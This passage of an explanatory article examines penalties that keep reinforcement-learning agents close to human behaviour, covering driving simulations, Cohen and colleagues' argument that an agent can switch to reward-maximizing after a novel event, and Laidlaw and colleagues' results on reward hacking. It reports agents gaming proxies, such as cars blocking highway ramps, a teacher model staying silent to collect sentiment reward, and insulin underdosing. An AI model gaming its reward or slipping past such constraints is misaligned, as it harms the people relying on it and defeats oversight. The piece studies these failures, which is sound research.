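| Clone of human drivers | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty roughly halved collisions, but one trip in seven still ended in a collision. The paper's headline figures of 93% success and 3% collisions come from the training scenes, with the same policy driving every car.

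The penalty also ran in the opposite direction to the one in the formula. It averaged over the actions that people favor, so it mainly discouraged the car from dropping common human actions, not from adding rare ones. In the library example with β = 1, this kind of penalty would let the robot take the shortcut 51% of the time, compared with 7% under the formula's penalty. It would also stay finite even for something people never do. Jacob and colleagues say the exact form of the penalty wasn't critical in their games, but it could matter a great deal where the concern is a rare and harmful action.

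The most recent results, from *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), are much better. The team again used 30 minutes of human driving but far more self-play, equivalent to about 63 years. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The comparison below uses 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic and includes SMART, a leading imitation system trained on 52 days of driving.

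| Measure | Self-play, no human data | Self-play, 30 minutes of human data | SMART, 52 days of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions where the car was at fault | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Completed the trip without either | 96.7% | 96.8% | 65.4% |

The human data reduced collisions, but cars left the road more often, and the share of successful trips did not rise. The change could still be worthwhile because the remaining crashes were milder, with the share above 15 miles per hour falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. Using 30 hours of human data instead of 30 minutes made no clear difference to at-fault collisions.

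The penalty changed the cars' pace most, raising the average trip from 38 steps to 64. Cornelisse and colleagues say the unpenalized cars hurried because of discounting, whereas people want to arrive on time but not as quickly as possible. The penalty also made the cars keep larger gaps and give way at intersections, although no one had written a rule for either.

The main alternative to human demonstrations is writing the rules. Cornelisse and colleagues point to GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system trained in self-play without human data, which needed nine individually tuned reward terms and other adjustments to drive naturally. Also in 2025, Chang and colleagues used a penalty like that of Cornelisse and colleagues, but relied on a model of human driving trained on 500,000 scenes. By mid-2026, a small amount of human data could replace a lot of reward design, at least in simulation.

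Replayed cars don't react, so they can't brake for a rude driver or be confused by one. In the 200 hardest scenes, the penalized cars' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. None of the cars drove among live human drivers.

These games and driving tests also differ from the library errand because understanding people helps the agent earn reward. A cook who ignores a partner serves less soup, and a car that ignores conventions crashes. The library robot, however, earns more by skipping the desk even if it understands perfectly what the librarian expects. A model of human behavior can't remove that incentive, so the robot's behavior depends on the penalty.

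### When the imitator is uncertain

A penalty for departing from human behavior usually measures an agent's distance from a model of people, not from people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent can stay close to a good model of people while doing things that no person would do.

Suppose the library paints its loan desk blue, and no recording shows a blue desk. The imitator predicts that people will probably carry on as before, with 1% of them walking past the desk, but it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to people always walking past blue desks. The robot then runs 100 errands and walks past the desk every time.

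Real people make each of these walkouts with a probability of 1%, so each one adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the divergence. With β = 1, the total penalty is about 460, more than twice the extra return of 200.

The total divergence from the imitator is only 6.9. The imitator predicts what comes next from what has happened so far, so each walkout raises the probability it assigns to "people always walk past blue desks". The first walkout adds 4.5 to the divergence, the second 2.3, the third 0.1, and the other 97 almost nothing. The robot is penalized once for switching to a new pattern of behavior but gains 2 on every errand, so the switch is worthwhile if it expects to run at least four errands.

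Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an ideal imitator, which considers every possible program for human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. "Act like a person until some event happens, then maximize reward" is only slightly longer than "act like a person". If the event has never happened, both programs fit all the recordings equally well. The penalty for switching therefore has a limit that depends mainly on how simply one can describe the event and the reward, and not on how safely the people behaved or how long the agent continues afterwards.

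More recordings help by making some events familiar, but simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The ideal imitator can't be built, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral played the student and served as the reference policy. The researchers fixed the agent's total divergence from this policy at either 10 or 20 per conversation.

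With a divergence limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little. With a limit of 10, the teacher stayed silent less consistently. Cohen and colleagues point out that a divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that the teacher keeps answering with silence in even that share of real conversations.

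GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and picked the original Mixtral teacher's over the agent's in 85% of comparisons with the limit of 10 and 89% with the limit of 20. The experiment used a strange reward and a model that is now old, and Cohen and colleagues say that it supports parts of their argument without confirming the theorem. But it shows why a limit on the average divergence per word can mislead. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the average divergence per word was lower, but silence was at least as common.

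They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. At the blue desk, one plausible model is that people never walk past. Walking past would then have a probability of 0, so the robot couldn't do it, whatever the reward. Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, this would keep the agent at least as close to the real people as a penalty based on their true behavior would. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

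### Penalizing where the agent ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a different problem, which would remain even with a perfect model of people. Small changes in an agent's actions can add up to a large change in the states it reaches. In one of their simulations, the agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. If the agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, its actions stay similar to that policy's, but the patient's blood sugar eventually leaves the healthy range.

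Under one definition, a reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys under normal human driving. But cars trained to maximize it blocked the ramps onto a highway, so traffic on the highway moved quickly while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

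This definition gives a clear threshold, but it leaves out some cases that people would call reward hacking. For example, it would not count a robot that never registered a loan but delivered books so much faster than people do that the true reward still went up overall.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. If r is the correlation and each gain is measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

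true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

χ² measures how far the agent's occupancy frequencies differ from those of the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.63. If χ² is 6, this lower bound falls below zero, and the agent may be doing harm. The paper also shows that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can give such a guarantee in general.

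The χ² measure also penalizes rare behavior much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If people take a route 1% of the time, and the route is treated as one choice, an agent that always takes it has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a χ² of 99. If people take it 1 time in 10,000, the figures are 9.2 and 9,999.

The researchers trained agents on faulty rewards in five environments and measured the true reward. In four of the environments, occupancy frequencies and action probabilities can diverge. The table shows median results, and higher numbers are better.

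| Environment | Reference policy | Faulty reward, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

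The occupancy penalty and the action penalty both prevented the collapse caused by training on the faulty reward alone. The occupancy penalty did better in all four environments. In the blood sugar task, it achieved most of the possible improvement, while the action penalty achieved none. In the fifth environment, a chatbot that gave single replies, the two penalties are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

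The results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well would have less need for a proxy. The theory includes a recommended strength, but calculating it requires knowing the proxy's correlation with the true reward. The occupancy penalty also requires a second neural network to estimate it, which learns to distinguish the agent's behavior from the reference policy's and can make mistakes.

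### What an agent gives up

Keeping an agent close to human behavior can also make it miss good moves that people rarely make. Suppose a move is as unlikely for a human as AlphaGo's move 37 (1 in 10,000) but raises the probability of winning by 5 percentage points over every alternative, and a win is worth 1. Under the penalty formula, an agent would play the move at least half the time only if β were below about 0.005. With β at 0.1, it would play the move about once in 6,000 games and lose most of the benefit.

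Lowering β to allow such moves also makes harmful shortcuts more likely, because the penalty doesn't distinguish better methods from harmful ones. If people check the returns trolley as rarely as they walk out without registering, and both save the robot the same number of steps, the formula gives both routes the same probability.

Holding an agent to human ways reduces performance much more in some tasks than in others. In the pandemic simulation, the occupancy penalty in the table achieved only 11% of the improvement from training on the true reward, compared with 86% for blood sugar. The penalized cars' trips took about two-thirds longer, but much of that time went to keeping their distance and giving way, which other drivers would hardly consider a loss. By contrast, DORA had no human games to constrain it, and it beat top players at two-player Diplomacy.

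Cohen and colleagues accept that any penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves. Their cautious imitator would still let an agent do somewhat better than people, but the agent could not take an action that the demonstrators would never take, however good that action is.
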